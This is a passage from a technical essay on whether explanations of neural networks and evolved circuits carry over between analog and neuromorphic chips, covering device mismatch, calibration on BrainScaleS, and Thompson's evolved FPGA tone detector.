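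When the whole network is trained, by contrast, the algorithm changes the weights only to reduce errors at the output, and different divisions of labour among the neurons can achieve this equally well. Two hidden neurons can swap roles. A neuron with a symmetrical S-shaped curve can also respond to points below its line instead of above it, provided its outgoing weight changes sign too. A network with two hidden neurons therefore has 2 × 2² = 8 arrangements that compute the same function. With four there are 24 × 2⁴ = 384, and with six there are 720 × 2⁶ = 46,080. If two chips start from random weights and reach what is otherwise the same solution, the chance that they end up with the same arrangement is one in 8 for the smallest network and one in 46,080 for the largest.

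Starting from chip 3's weights makes chip 2 much more likely to end up with the same arrangement. A few dozen iterations of whole-network training are also less likely to change that arrangement than a thousand would be. But Afroz and colleagues measured accuracy and training time, so it is unknown whether the neurons still matched at the end. The recordings their method requires would be enough to check.

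### Reading roles off learned weights

The Pong experiment on the BrainScaleS-2 prototype shows in more detail what copied weights contain. Wunderlich and colleagues trained a network with no hidden layer. Each of its 32 input units represents a position of the ball, and each of its 32 neurons represents a position of the paddle. The paddle moves toward the position whose neuron fires most. Aiming at exactly the right position earns a reward of 1, and the reward drops by 0.3 for each column of error until it reaches zero.

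Learned weights correlated with firing thresholds (0.76) because learning pushed the weights for unrewarded moves below the smallest weight that gave the neuron more than a 5% chance of firing. The squared correlation is 0.58, so more than half of the variation among those weights goes along with a property unrelated to the game, how easily the neurons fire.

Reading neurons' roles off such weights can mislead. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that one neuron starts to fire at a weight of 10 on the chip's scale of 0 to 63, and another only at 25. Learning might leave them with unrewarded weights of 8 and 22. This ball position would then make neither neuron fire, but someone who took the weights as strengths of influence would conclude that it drives the second almost three times as strongly as the first. To compare the neurons, a researcher needs each weight relative to its own neuron's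 threshold. The stored weights don't include the thresholds, so the researcher has to measure the chip in question.

The shuffling test shows how much the network's performance depended on this fit. Over 100 random shuffles, the mean expected reward, averaged over all ball positions, fell from 0.73 to 0.37, and the share of positions in which the paddle would catch the ball fell from 85% to 47%. Training each shuffled network for another 50,000 learning iterations raised these figures to 0.67 and 81%.

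Random play earns about 0.1, so the shuffled networks kept a little over 40% of the gain from training. Shuffling removed the finer adjustment to each neuron, so the remaining gain presumably came from the broad pattern in the weights, which are strongest between matching positions of ball and paddle.

Shuffling neurons on one chip only approximates moving to another chip, because it leaves out differences that affect a whole chip, such as errors in shared bias circuits. However, the team had not calibrated the neurons individually for this test, which probably made the damage worse. The fixed differences between circuits are certainly large enough to matter. *Demonstrating Hybrid Learning in a Flexible Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2016) reports synapse measurements from three chips of the same architecture, in which circuits differed substantially from one another but each varied little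 between trials. Learning therefore has a stable pattern to adapt to on each chip.

Relearning restores the original roles in this network because the task fixes them. The experimenters decided which neuron means "move to column 8", and the reward trains the network to use it that way. The explanation that each ball position most strongly drives the matching paddle neuron should therefore hold again after each reshuffle and relearning, even though the individual weights have changed. Hidden neurons have no assigned meaning, so in a deeper network, relearning could restore performance with the hidden neurons in different roles.

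Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that chips can serve as drop-in replacements for one another, but they base this on moving hyperparameters between three chips, rather than a trained network. These hyperparameters, which stay fixed during learning, were the neurons' time constants and voltages and the properties of the circuits that detect correlated spikes. The searches on the second and third chips also started from the first chip's result, so the three sets of hyperparameters were related from the outset.

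### Designs that run the same weights on every chip

Guo, Merrikh-Bayat and colleagues had far more success with copied weights in *180-nm NOR-Flash Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Image Classifier*. Their network uses about 100,000 floating-gate cells to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The team trained it in software and converted the result into a target current for each cell. On each of three chips, an automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusted and measured every cell until its current was within about 5% of the target. The chips classified 94.7%, 94.1% and 94.2% of the test images correctly. The 94.7% score is within 2 points of the team's best result in simulations of the network.

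The three chips therefore received the same weights, but the charge stored in each cell could differ from chip to chip, because each cell got however much it needed to produce the right current.

The chips that Afroz and colleagues tested also store weights on floating gates, so the storage technology doesn't explain why they did so much worse. A likelier reason is that less of their circuit is checked during programming. In the arrays of Guo and colleagues, the cell that stores a weight also does the multiplying, so measuring its current checks both. In the chips of Afroz and colleagues, the stored value controls a separate six-transistor multiplier. That multiplier has no adjustment of its own, and the neurons it feeds have uncorrected offsets. The size of the network probably matters too, because many small errors cancel across 784 inputs, while a network with two hidden neurons has very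 few errors to average.

Even careful programming leaves some differences between chips. The chip with the most accurately tuned cells, which were off by 3.6% on average, was not the best classifier. Guo and colleagues suspect that variation elsewhere in the circuit, such as in the amplifiers, is the cause.

Weights can also be hard to measure. According to *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026), engineers can write a weight accurately only if they can read it accurately. The paper compares two ways of estimating weights from the measured outputs of a floating-gate array, one that assumes an ideal array and one that allows for crosstalk and voltage losses along the wires. An explanation based on measured weights therefore depends partly on the model the researcher used to estimate them.

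An explanation that refers to effective weights has a good chance of holding on all three digit-recognition chips, because the programming gives each connection nearly the same strength on every chip and no later training changes what each connection does. The chips' similar accuracies don't prove this, since they could still misclassify different images.

Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025) recorded enough data to examine that possibility in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*. Each weight on their chip is a capacitor whose size the designers fixed before manufacture, so the weights can't change. The network classifies black-and-white images of 8 × 8 pixels by which of four directions an arrow points in. It has 12 hidden neurons and 4 output neurons, each of which compares two voltages and outputs a 1 or a 0.

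The team ran 4,078 images through five chips, ten times on each. Each chip's average accuracy was between 0.84 and 2.18 points below the software network's 98.65%. The standard deviation over the ten runs was less than 0.14 points on every chip.

The chips agreed with the software on individual images less consistently than these averages suggest. Across all the chips and runs, 90.3% of the images always received the same answer as in software, and the other 9.7% received a different one at least once. A typical run can have disagreed with the software on at most about 5% of the images, because the software was nearly always right and more disagreement would have lowered the chip's accuracy below the published figures. The images on which they disagreed must therefore have varied somewhat between runs or chips.

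Raghav and colleagues could also see which neurons were responsible, because the hidden layer's outputs are connected to external pins on the chip. When a neuron gave the wrong output, the two voltages it was comparing were usually almost equal. In 89% of such cases, the software model predicted a gap of less than 30 mV. The chips' internal voltages differed from the predicted ones by about 18 mV on average, enough to reverse a close comparison. Most errors arose in the hidden layer. The gaps in the output layer were mostly above 100 mV, which kept the final answer stable.

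This is encouraging for explanations at the level of single neurons. Training could not have reassigned the neurons' roles, and each neuron behaved as designed except when its input left it close to its switching point. A researcher could use the software model to list the images on which an explanation is likely to fail on an untested chip. Likewise, the explanation of the two-input neuron in the earlier calculation fails when mismatch exceeds the margin between the input and the threshold. However, the team compared the neurons only under ordinary inputs. Forcing hidden neurons on or off would be a stronger test.

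### How training on one device affects the others

Few designs let engineers verify every weight or leave such wide margins. *The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026), which simulates a circuit designed to learn on the chip, shows that copied weights can quickly lose accuracy as mismatch grows. Weights copied from software kept an accuracy of 93.3% at a threshold mismatch of 1.3 mV. The median over ten simulated circuits was 86.7% at 3 mV and 76.7% at 5 mV, where the worst circuit reached 53%.

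Part of the loss came from the output cells, whose gains scaled the class scores differently on every circuit. If a circuit computes good evidence for each class but then multiplies the evidence for one class by too much, an explanation of the earlier processing still holds, although the final answers are often wrong. When the four worst circuits continued learning from the copied weights, their accuracy rose from 53–63% to 88–96%.

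Cramer and colleagues deliberately varied the mismatch on real hardware. They gave each BrainScaleS-2 neuron its own target time constants and threshold, with a spread of 0 to 50%, so that a single chip could stand in for many. Even on the calibrated chip, weights copied from software did worse than weights from chip-in-the-loop training, and the gap grew much wider as the spread increased. A spread of up to 30% hardly affected chip-in-the-loop training.

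The networks' mechanisms may differ even though their accuracy is steady. Each network had 246 hidden neurons and learned weights that suited its own pattern of time constants and thresholds.

Fitting a network closely to one device can also make it worse on others. Xu, Luo and colleagues simulated optical networks in *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (2024). A network trained with one device in the loop scored 92.3% on that device but 58.6% on others, while weights chosen to tolerate small errors held 95.2%. *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* (2022) proposes training once on a deliberately faulty optical design, so that the trained network works on any copy with smaller errors.

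Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework*, used reservoir computing, in which an untrained physical system turns an input into a varied set of responses and only the readout, a weighted sum of those responses, is trained. Each physical system was a set of three memristors. In one task, recognising spoken digits, three readouts, each trained on a different set, scored 28.2, 67.8 and 81.8% when the team moved them to a fourth set. A single readout trained on the first three sets together scored 92.4% on the fourth.

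The fourth set was only partly new. According to the team's list of memristor positions, two of its three memristors had already appeared in the same positions in the training sets, and the readout that scored 81.8% came from a set that contained both. A test with single niobium oxide memristors avoided this overlap and showed an even larger improvement. A readout trained on one device scored 13.8% on another, while one trained on several devices scored 89.4%, about the same as the 88% from training on the test device itself.

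Pooled training could help explanations transfer because a readout that has to work on several devices gains little from a quirk of any one of them. Its weights are the same on every device, so the claim about which responses count as evidence for which digit is the same too. The memristors still differ, chiefly in how strongly they react to a voltage pulse, so an explanation of how the responses arise would need to be checked on each device. Zhang and colleagues also found that pooling helped most when the new device fell within the range of variation of the training devices.

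### Networks that depend on mismatch

Some designers rely on mismatch instead of trying to overcome it. If all neurons respond to an input in the same way, adding more mostly duplicates information. *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* (2022) gives rules of thumb from biological data: extra neurons stop adding information after about a hundred if they are alike, but only after a few thousand if they differ somewhat. On an analog chip, mismatch already makes neurons differ.

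*Spatiotemporal Pattern Recognition in Single Mixed-Signal VLSI Neurons with Heterogeneous Dynamic Synapses* (2021) describes neurons on the DYNAP-SE chip that respond to particular patterns of spikes arriving over several inputs. Such a neuron fires when the effects of its inputs coincide. Because of mismatch, synapses with the same setting respond at different speeds, so only some spike patterns produce effects that coincide at a given neuron. Mismatch provides this variety without additional circuits. An explanation of what one of these neurons detects has to include the speeds of its synapses. On another chip with the same settings, the neuron in the same position would probably respond to a different pattern.

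Costa and De Luca (2025), in *Continuous signal sparse encoding using analog neuromorphic variability*, tested how much of a network's performance comes from such differences. Their networks of 16 or 128 neurons on DYNAP-SE turn a brief signal, such as a single bump, into a pattern of firing times. Each neuron fires at most once, and only its timing relative to the median neuron matters. A linear decoder then recovers properties of the signal, such as the bump's height and width. The team used two cores on each of three chips. With the better network size for each type of signal, the correlation between decoded and true values averaged 0.94.

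They then made the networks more uniform by giving more and more of the neurons the same weights. Performance fell, but it stayed above 60% of its original level even when all the weights were identical. Mismatch must account for the remaining performance, because if the neurons had also been identical, they would all have fired together apart from temporal noise. Every firing time would then have equalled the median, and the decoder would have had no information to use.

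The nominal design of a network like this is a poor guide to its mechanism. Making neurons more alike helped the classifiers that Afroz and colleagues copied from chip to chip, but it would damage this encoder. A researcher who simulated the uniform version with perfectly matched transistors would find no working mechanism.

The general account of the encoder is that neurons with varied properties turn the shape of a signal into an order of firing. This should hold on any chip with enough mismatch, and the results from three chips support it. An account that names individual neurons is much less likely to transfer. Within a given network, the firing order was highly repeatable, scoring 0.90 on a measure where values near 1 indicate a fixed sequence. But if two neurons have the same settings and inputs, either is equally likely to fire first on another chip, so a decoder that relied on their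 order could fail there.

Temporal noise can be part of a mechanism too. In the Pong experiment, random variation in the neurons' spike counts made the network try different moves, and the reward reinforced the good ones. When Wunderlich and colleagues simulated the network in software with identical neurons and no noise, it never got beyond chance, but it learned once they added artificial noise. An explanation that relies on temporal noise should transfer more easily than one that relies on mismatch, because it requires only that spike counts vary by a suitable amount, whereas the encoder's firing order depends on which neurons are fast and which are slow.

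Costa and De Luca's encoder also depends on the individual chip through its weights. The team found these with a simple evolutionary algorithm that changed the connections step by step and kept the changes that improved decoding. Such a search can exploit accidental properties of the chip, as expected from Hinton's argument, but this one could adjust only the connections and three time constants. The search that produced Adrian Thompson's tone detector in the 1990s had far more freedom to change the circuit itself.

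## The evolved tone detector, explained on one chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes Thompson's experiment at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. Thompson wanted to know what a search program would do with a real chip if nobody imposed the usual rules of circuit design. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of logic cells whose functions and connections a user sets by loading bits into the chip's memory. It was an ordinary digital chip, but the evolved circuit used it as an analog device.

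### A search on real silicon

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 V for one tone and 0 V for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock and count the ticks between peaks. Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip, and the circuit could use only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's cells. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a signal passing through all 100 would come out within 0.5 microseconds. A 10 kHz wave stays high for 50 microseconds at a time and a 1 kHz wave for 500. The circuit therefore had to tell apart intervals at least a hundred times longer than one pass through all its cells.

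A string of 1,800 bits configured the 100 cells. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, started with 50 random strings. It loaded each string onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. It kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 members of the next generation mostly from high scorers. It often spliced two parents together, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

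The best circuit in the first generation gave a constant 5 V whatever the input. By generation 220 the best one more or less copied its input, and by generation 1,400 its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Some of the outputs during this process made no sense as digital signals. A logic gate is an amplifier with a very high gain, and its output settles at 0 or 1 if it has enough time. Digital designers allow enough time for this, but Thompson's program scored only the circuit's output voltage, so nothing kept the gates inside from working as amplifiers.

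### Which cells matter

To find out which cells contributed, Thompson first traced every wired route that could reach the output. Only about half the cells and wires lay on such a route. A program then searched for the largest set of cells the circuit could do without. It picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and repeated the tone test for longer than during evolution. It released the cell if the score fell and otherwise left it clamped, then tried another.

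Some cells in the top-left corner each had so little effect that the program did not detect it, but clamping them all noticeably reduced performance. Thompson decided whether such cells mattered by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. A researcher who tests components only one at a time could dismiss a whole group like this as irrelevant.

The search left a working circuit of 32 cells, some of which had no wired route to the output. Clamping one of these cells, in the top-left corner, only added stray pulses or a short delay before the output changed. Clamping another, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit, although none of its neighbours used its output. Thompson suspected that such cells acted through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling between adjacent parts.

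Thompson also tried other frequencies, with the chip's case at three temperatures. The case had stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C during evolution. At 31.2 °C, the output was a steady 5 V above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 V below 1.6 kHz. At frequencies in between, it alternated rapidly between the two voltages. A 60-watt light bulb near the chip raised the temperature to 43.0 °C, and the output for the higher tone then occasionally dipped to 0 V. Opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening lowered the temperature to 23.5 °C, and the output for the lower tone then occasionally pulsed to 5 V.

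Heating the chip raised the changeover frequency, and cooling lowered it. The circuit still separated high tones from low ones in both cases, but any claim about the frequency at which it does so has to include the temperature.

### How the circuit measures a pulse

Thompson told New Scientist, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works" (Davidson, 1997, *Creatures from primordial silicon*). Two years later, he and a colleague, Paul Layzell, published an analysis that explained most of how it worked.

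They found that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low, and that it settled within 200 nanoseconds. A continuous tone was not needed, since a single short pulse switched the output high and a single long one switched it low. The length of the low intervals made no difference, so the circuit was responding to the width of each high pulse rather than to frequency itself. Converted into pulse widths, the measurements at 31.2 °C imply that the circuit assigned pulses shorter than about 0.11 ms to the higher tone and those longer than about 0.31 ms to the lower.

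Next, they assumed for the moment that every cell was an ordinary logic gate, drew the resulting circuit diagram, and divided it into parts A, B and C. In many of the gates, one input can make the others irrelevant. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 regardless of the others. When the circuit's input goes high, a cascade of such gates breaks every feedback loop in A and B, and both parts stop changing within 20 nanoseconds. Part C then holds its last value by feeding its output back to itself, and this value is also the output of the whole circuit.

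By this account, no signal in the circuit changes while the input is high, yet the output afterwards depends on how long the input was high. Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity and found that the chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse. They also routed internal signals one at a time to an external pin and saw no activity. Some of these probes altered or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, a risk with any analog chip, but the researchers observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit could still distinguish pulses. They also built a detector from two cells to find pulses too brief to show up at the pin, and it detected none.

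They then tried to reproduce the circuit in simulation and with separate chips. The simulation never distinguished the tones, however they varied the delays and stray capacitances. The copy built from separate chips didn't either, although they imitated the way the FPGA implements its gates and matched the relative delays. They did confirm with both versions that the circuit goes quiet during a pulse.

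Another clue came from the evolutionary record. The first ancestor that responded to frequency oscillated after each pulse, at one of two rates depending on how long the pulse lasted. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details that should not matter, such as the source of an input that a cell's function ignored.

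In the final circuit, part A still oscillates in one of two ways when a pulse ends, and parts B and C turn the difference during the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this conversion well enough to reproduce it in simulation. The conversion depends critically on the delays along the connections from A to B and C. This explains the influence of the unwired cells, which all lie on or beside those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with those cells on the chip.

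They could not find out how the length of a pulse determines the way part A starts to oscillate. They ruled out circulating pulses, self-heating, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. One guess was that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

The temperature tests fit this guess fairly well. Between 31.2 and 43.0 °C, the frequency needed for a steady 5 V rose from 4.5 kHz to above 10.4 kHz, the exact frequency of the higher tone, so whatever keeps time had more than doubled in speed. Logic gates of that era generally slowed down a little as they warmed, but leakage currents, by a common rule of thumb, double with roughly every 10 °C. Charging or discharging a capacitance through leakage would therefore speed up by about the right amount, though this does not identify the capacitance.

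### The portable part and the chip-bound part

The finished explanation is a set of claims that differ in how much they depend on the original chip.

| Claim | Reproduced off the chip? | Where it should hold |
|---|---|---|
| A high input stops all activity within about 20 ns | Yes | Any chip of this type, and copies built from other parts |
| B and C turn A's first 100 ns of oscillation into a steady output | Yes, in simulation | Any version with suitable delays between the parts |
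| The length of a pulse determines how A starts to oscillate | No | Probably other chips of this type, but not other hardware |
| The unwired cells set the delays to the right values | Only the effect of changing the delays | The place on the chip where the circuit evolved |

No plausible mismatch between chips could overturn the claim about stopping, because even the shorter pulse lasts 2,500 times as long as A and B need to go quiet. The claim also implies that the circuit is very unlikely to switch to some new behaviour after hours of normal operation, since every high pulse resets it. Thompson and Layzell could conclude this without knowing what kept time.

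The explanation of B and C transfers to another chip as long as A starts in one of two distinguishable ways and the delays are suitable. If the detector failed on a second chip, a researcher could check these two conditions separately instead of restarting the analysis.

The timing source depends on the hardware, but probably not on one particular copy of it. To see how specialised the circuit had become, Thompson loaded the final population of 50 onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit's score fell by about 7%, as it would if the gap between its average outputs narrowed from 5 V to 4.65 V. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

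When Thompson and Layzell later used a different chip of the same type, the circuit performed worse, but they did not report that it failed. If the timing had come from a defect at one spot on one chip, the circuit should have stopped telling the tones apart once it was moved. A property common to all chips of this type, such as capacitance from the cell layout, fits the results better. Small differences between regions or chips would then disturb the finely adjusted delays without removing the source of the timing.

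The perfect score after 100 generations does not prove that the repaired circuit worked in the same way as before, because the search could have changed the mechanism as well as the delays. But at least one circuit in the population already worked almost perfectly before the repair began, so there was little need for a new mechanism.

The Pong network's score fell far more when its neurons were shuffled. The two scores are not directly comparable, but the tone detector was evidently less fragile than is commonly believed.

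That reputation comes largely from popular accounts. Davidson correctly reported that Thompson had moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, but also wrote that it stopped working when Thompson disconnected five cells with no route to the output. In Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), disabling any one of the five stops the circuit from telling the tones apart. According to Thompson's paper, clamping an unwired cell in the top-left corner had only a small effect, while clamping the one at the bottom right had a large effect. Davidson also counted the five cells as additional to the 32, which is probably why Damn Interesting gives a total of 37.

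The circuit worked perfectly over a range of 10 °C and imperfectly some way beyond it, although *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, states that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. The belief that it would fail on any other chip may go back to Thompson's first paper. Thompson asks there whether the configuration would "no longer work" on a nominally identical chip, but the experiment that follows used the original one.

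### Evolved oscillators on other chips

Another evolved circuit failed outright when moved to other chips. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved a clockless oscillator on a newer FPGA, the Lattice iCE40, to reproduce an earlier Thompson circuit with a period of about a millisecond. They then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third gave a stronger signal at about 30 kHz, about thirty times too fast.

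The oscillator was also very sensitive to temperature. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to 0 V. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the chip produced no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up.

For comparison, the team designed an oscillator by hand, in which a signal loops through every block in the chip's central column in turn. On four chips it ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, a coefficient of variation of 2.4%. On all four, the delay around the loop explains the frequency, even though the frequency itself differs. Individual blocks may well vary by more than 2.4%, because a loop through 96 of them averages out much of the local variation. The evolved oscillator could have depended on a few particular blocks, without this averaging.

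The circuit was also a poor oscillator on its own chip. Its output was a steady high voltage with irregular dips, and its frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz. The fitness score depended only on the number of pulses in one second, so the search did not favour evenly spaced pulses. Testing one circuit on three chips gives little evidence of how often evolved circuits fail completely.

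Some older evolved oscillators still worked on other chips. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that their frequencies depended on the temperature and on the particular piece of silicon. According to Harding, Miller and Rietman in *Evolution in Materio*, the frequency changed only slightly on another chip. One of these oscillators produced a sawtooth wave between about 1.5 and 3.8 V, a range that the chip's logic treats as neither 0 nor 1. Its transistors were therefore working as analog devices, yet it still oscillated on another chip, so analog operation alone does not confine a circuit to one chip.

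*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a new tone detector evolved on the iCE40, with over 130 times more configurations per second than earlier approaches. At that speed, researchers could run a larger test: evolve many detectors independently, check whether they share a timing source, and try each one on many chips.

### Evolved circuits and trained networks

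Thompson saw a connection with neuromorphic engineering and cited Carver Mead, a founder of the field, who built analog neural circuits around what semiconductor devices naturally do. Like Thompson's search, training on a neuromorphic chip relies on measuring how a physical chip performs, so Hinton's worry about accidental properties applies to both.

Training a network on BrainScaleS-2 is much more constrained, however. Thompson's program could set the function of every cell and the connections between neighbours, while training mainly changes the weights between neurons whose circuits engineers have designed, simulated and calibrated. A new weight can compensate for a neuron that fires too easily but cannot turn the neuron into a different kind of component.

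The tone detector also had to measure fractions of a millisecond with components that react in nanoseconds. A search under those conditions favours any circuit that exploits a slow process in the chip, even one the manufacturer had no reason to keep uniform. Neuromorphic neurons and synapses have capacitors to set their timing, so a researcher who moves to a second chip at least knows where the timing comes from, even if its exact value differs.

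Thompson and Layzell later evolved another tone detector under a range of operating conditions, with a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuit could use or ignore. The circuit used the clock, and a digital simulation reproduced its behaviour exactly. Because they had changed both the test conditions and the available components, it is hard to say which change made the difference. But a search with few constraints can evidently produce a circuit that more than one kind of chip can run.

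The method of learning matters too. Cramer and colleagues calculated weight changes with a software model that assumed ideal neurons. The model leaves out any interference between wires on the chip, so the calculated changes could strengthen that interference only by accident. A method that keeps whatever scores well can select for it. Costa and De Luca's search on DYNAP-SE worked this way, which makes it closer to Thompson's.

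Some brain-inspired hardware is even closer to the evolved tone detector. EEJournal's *Designless brain like chips created through artificial evolution* describes a network of up to 100 gold nanoparticles, each acting as a tiny transistor. Researchers configure the network by artificial evolution, without knowing exactly how the particles connect. If the particles are arranged differently in every device, the parts identified in an explanation of one network will have no obvious counterparts in another.

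## Calibration, averaging and training for robustness

Unlike the parts of a gold-nanoparticle network, each neuron on a neuromorphic chip has a counterpart on every other copy of the chip, and engineers try to make the counterparts behave alike. If they succeeded completely, all copies would run the same network and one explanation would apply to all of them. Coming close would help too, so whether an explanation transfers depends on how large the remaining differences are and whether they affect it.

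### Calibrating BrainScaleS neuron by neuron

BrainScaleS-1, the predecessor of BrainScaleS-2, consists of 384 chips on one uncut silicon wafer, with 512 neurons on each chip. Schmidt, Montes and colleagues (2023) describe in *From Clean Room to Machine Room* how software calibrates the neurons. One parameter it calibrates is the refractory period, the pause after a spike during which a neuron cannot fire. A control current, I_pulse, sets the length of this pause, and a larger current makes it shorter.

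The software first raises the neuron's resting voltage above its firing threshold, which makes the neuron fire continuously. It sets I_pulse to its maximum and measures the interval between spikes, ISI₀. This is the shortest interval the neuron can reach, so the software counts the refractory period there as zero. It then measures the interval at several other values of I_pulse and calculates the refractory period for each:

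τ_ref = ISI − ISI₀

Finally, it fits a curve to each neuron's measurements,

I_pulse = 1 / (c₀ + c₁ τ_ref)

and stores c₀ and c₁ in a database. When a user later requests a certain refractory period, the software looks up the two constants and works out the current that this particular neuron needs. The other neuron parameters go through a similar routine, in a fixed order because some measurements rely on parameters that earlier steps have already calibrated.

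Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues (2017), in *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop*, list the typical variation between neurons that remains after calibration. They give voltages and times on the biological scale, which the software converts to the chip's scale.

| Parameter | Target | Variation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Firing threshold | −37.5 mV | 0.5% |
| Excitatory reversal potential | 0 mV | 0.5% |
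| Reset voltage | −64 mV | 2% |
| Inhibitory reversal potential | −80 mV | 5% |
| Resting voltage | −40 mV | 10% |
| Synaptic time constants | 5 ms | 10% |
| Membrane time constant | 20 ms | 10% |

Small percentage variations in voltage can still matter because the resting voltage and the threshold are close together. The percentages presumably refer to the chip's own voltage scale, since 0.5% of 0 mV would be zero. On that scale, the resting voltage is 1 V and the threshold is 1.05 V. Taken literally, a 10% variation in resting voltage is 100 mV, twice the gap between the two, so some calibrated neurons would fire without any input. This may be too pessimistic, because Schmidt and colleagues later found the resting voltage easier to calibrate than the refractory period.

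According to Schmitt and colleagues, most of the remaining variation comes from how the wafer stores its settings. It holds them as charge on floating gates, and the charge differs slightly each time the software writes it. The same wafer therefore runs a slightly different network after each reload. A researcher who repeats an intervention without reloading the settings will not see this variation. BrainScaleS-2 removes the problem by storing its settings digitally.

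Connection strengths are harder to calibrate. BrainScaleS-1 can record only 12 membrane voltages at once, so measuring every neuron with every synapse setting would take too long. Schmidt and colleagues therefore fitted one average relation between stored weight and actual strength for the whole wafer, which left differences between neuron circuits as the main source of error. This error is a problem for circuit-level explanations, which usually depend on how strongly one neuron drives another.

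On a typical wafer, about 10% of the roughly 182,000 neurons failed at least one calibration step, and the software leaves them out of experiments. The faulty neurons are in different places on another wafer, so the same network has to run on different circuits. An explanation can still apply on the other wafer if it identifies neurons by their place in the network instead of their position on the wafer.

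### From a factor of four to 7%

BrainScaleS-2 has far more converters for reading voltages, so engineers can calibrate the strength of synaptic input for every neuron. Weis, Spilger and colleagues (2020), in *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, used the chip without spikes to multiply inputs by weights. Before calibration, neurons' responses to the same input differed by up to a factor of four. Calibration reduced the variation to about 7%.

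Even on a well-calibrated chip, the remaining 7% error can make a neuron lose its role if that role depends on a close balance between positive and negative inputs. In this mode, a neuron adds up its inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. If all its inputs are 7% too strong, its output is 7% too large, but it still responds to the same images. However, calibration treats positive and negative inputs separately, and their errors can go in opposite directions. Suppose a neuron should receive +10 and −9, for a total of 1. If the positive input is 7% too strong and the negative one 7% too weak, the total is 2.3. If the errors are reversed, the total is −0.3 and the neuron outputs zero.

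Such errors add up across a whole network. Weis and colleagues trained a network in software to recognise handwritten digits. With weights rounded to the chip's precision, it scored 98.1% in software but 92.1% on the calibrated chip. Further training with the chip in the loop raised its accuracy on the chip to 98.0%.

They also removed the calibration in steps, using a smaller network. Accuracy fell sharply at first, but a single pass through the training data restored it to 96.1% even on the fully uncalibrated chip, compared with 96.3% on the calibrated one. Training can therefore largely replace calibration for accuracy, but less so for explanations. On calibrated chips, a stored weight represents roughly the same strength everywhere, so two chips can run the same weights and a researcher can compare them directly. After training on an uncalibrated chip, the weights also contain corrections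 for that chip's neurons, as in the Pong network.

### The insect-navigation network

Calibration has the best chance of preserving an explanation when engineers know the mechanism before they build it. The network in *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* copies a circuit that neuroscientists worked out in bees. It allows a simulated bee to wander at random and then fly straight home. Each type of neuron has a role:

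- Four compass neurons stand for north, east, south and west, and each fires faster the closer the bee's heading is to its direction.
- Two speed neurons respond to the movement of the scene past the left and right eyes.
- Eight integrator neurons, four on each side of the brain, keep track of the direction and distance to home.
- Eight steering neurons compare the way home with the current heading, turned 90° to the left or right.
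- Two motor neurons add up the steering neurons' activity on each side and turn the bee.

A digital processor on the chip simulates the compass and speed neurons, and analog circuits implement the other 18. The processor also updates the memory. Every integrator receives a steady stream of spikes through a connection of adjustable weight w, and at each step

w_new = w_old + h (r_speed − r_compass − k)

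where r_speed and r_compass are the firing rates of its speed and compass neurons, and h and k are constants. While the bee flies north, the north compass neuron fires fastest, so the north integrators' weights grow least and the south integrators' weights grow most. South is then the way home.

Calibration gives each type of neuron the response its role requires. The integrators must fire at a rate proportional to w, or the steering neurons would receive a distorted version of the stored distance. The steering and motor neurons must follow the multiplication rule quoted earlier, in which inhibition scales down excitation. Calibrating to these targets comes closest to the ideal case for transfer, because the same account of what each neuron does fits any chip that meets them.

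The account holds best in the middle of the firing range. On long trips, some integrators approach their maximum rate and can no longer signal how far the bee has gone in their direction. The bee then sometimes heads for one of the compass axes before turning home. The stored weights are correct and still hold the way home, but the firing rates no longer represent it. Calibration therefore keeps explanations of single neurons valid mainly near the operating point at which engineers matched the neurons.

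Even there, the bee missed its home by an average of 4.9% of the typical distance it had travelled from home, measured over 1,000 journeys. It circled a point consistently to one side of home. The design treats all directions alike and the outward journeys were random, so the offset probably came from fixed differences between the circuits. It would probably be in a different direction on another chip.

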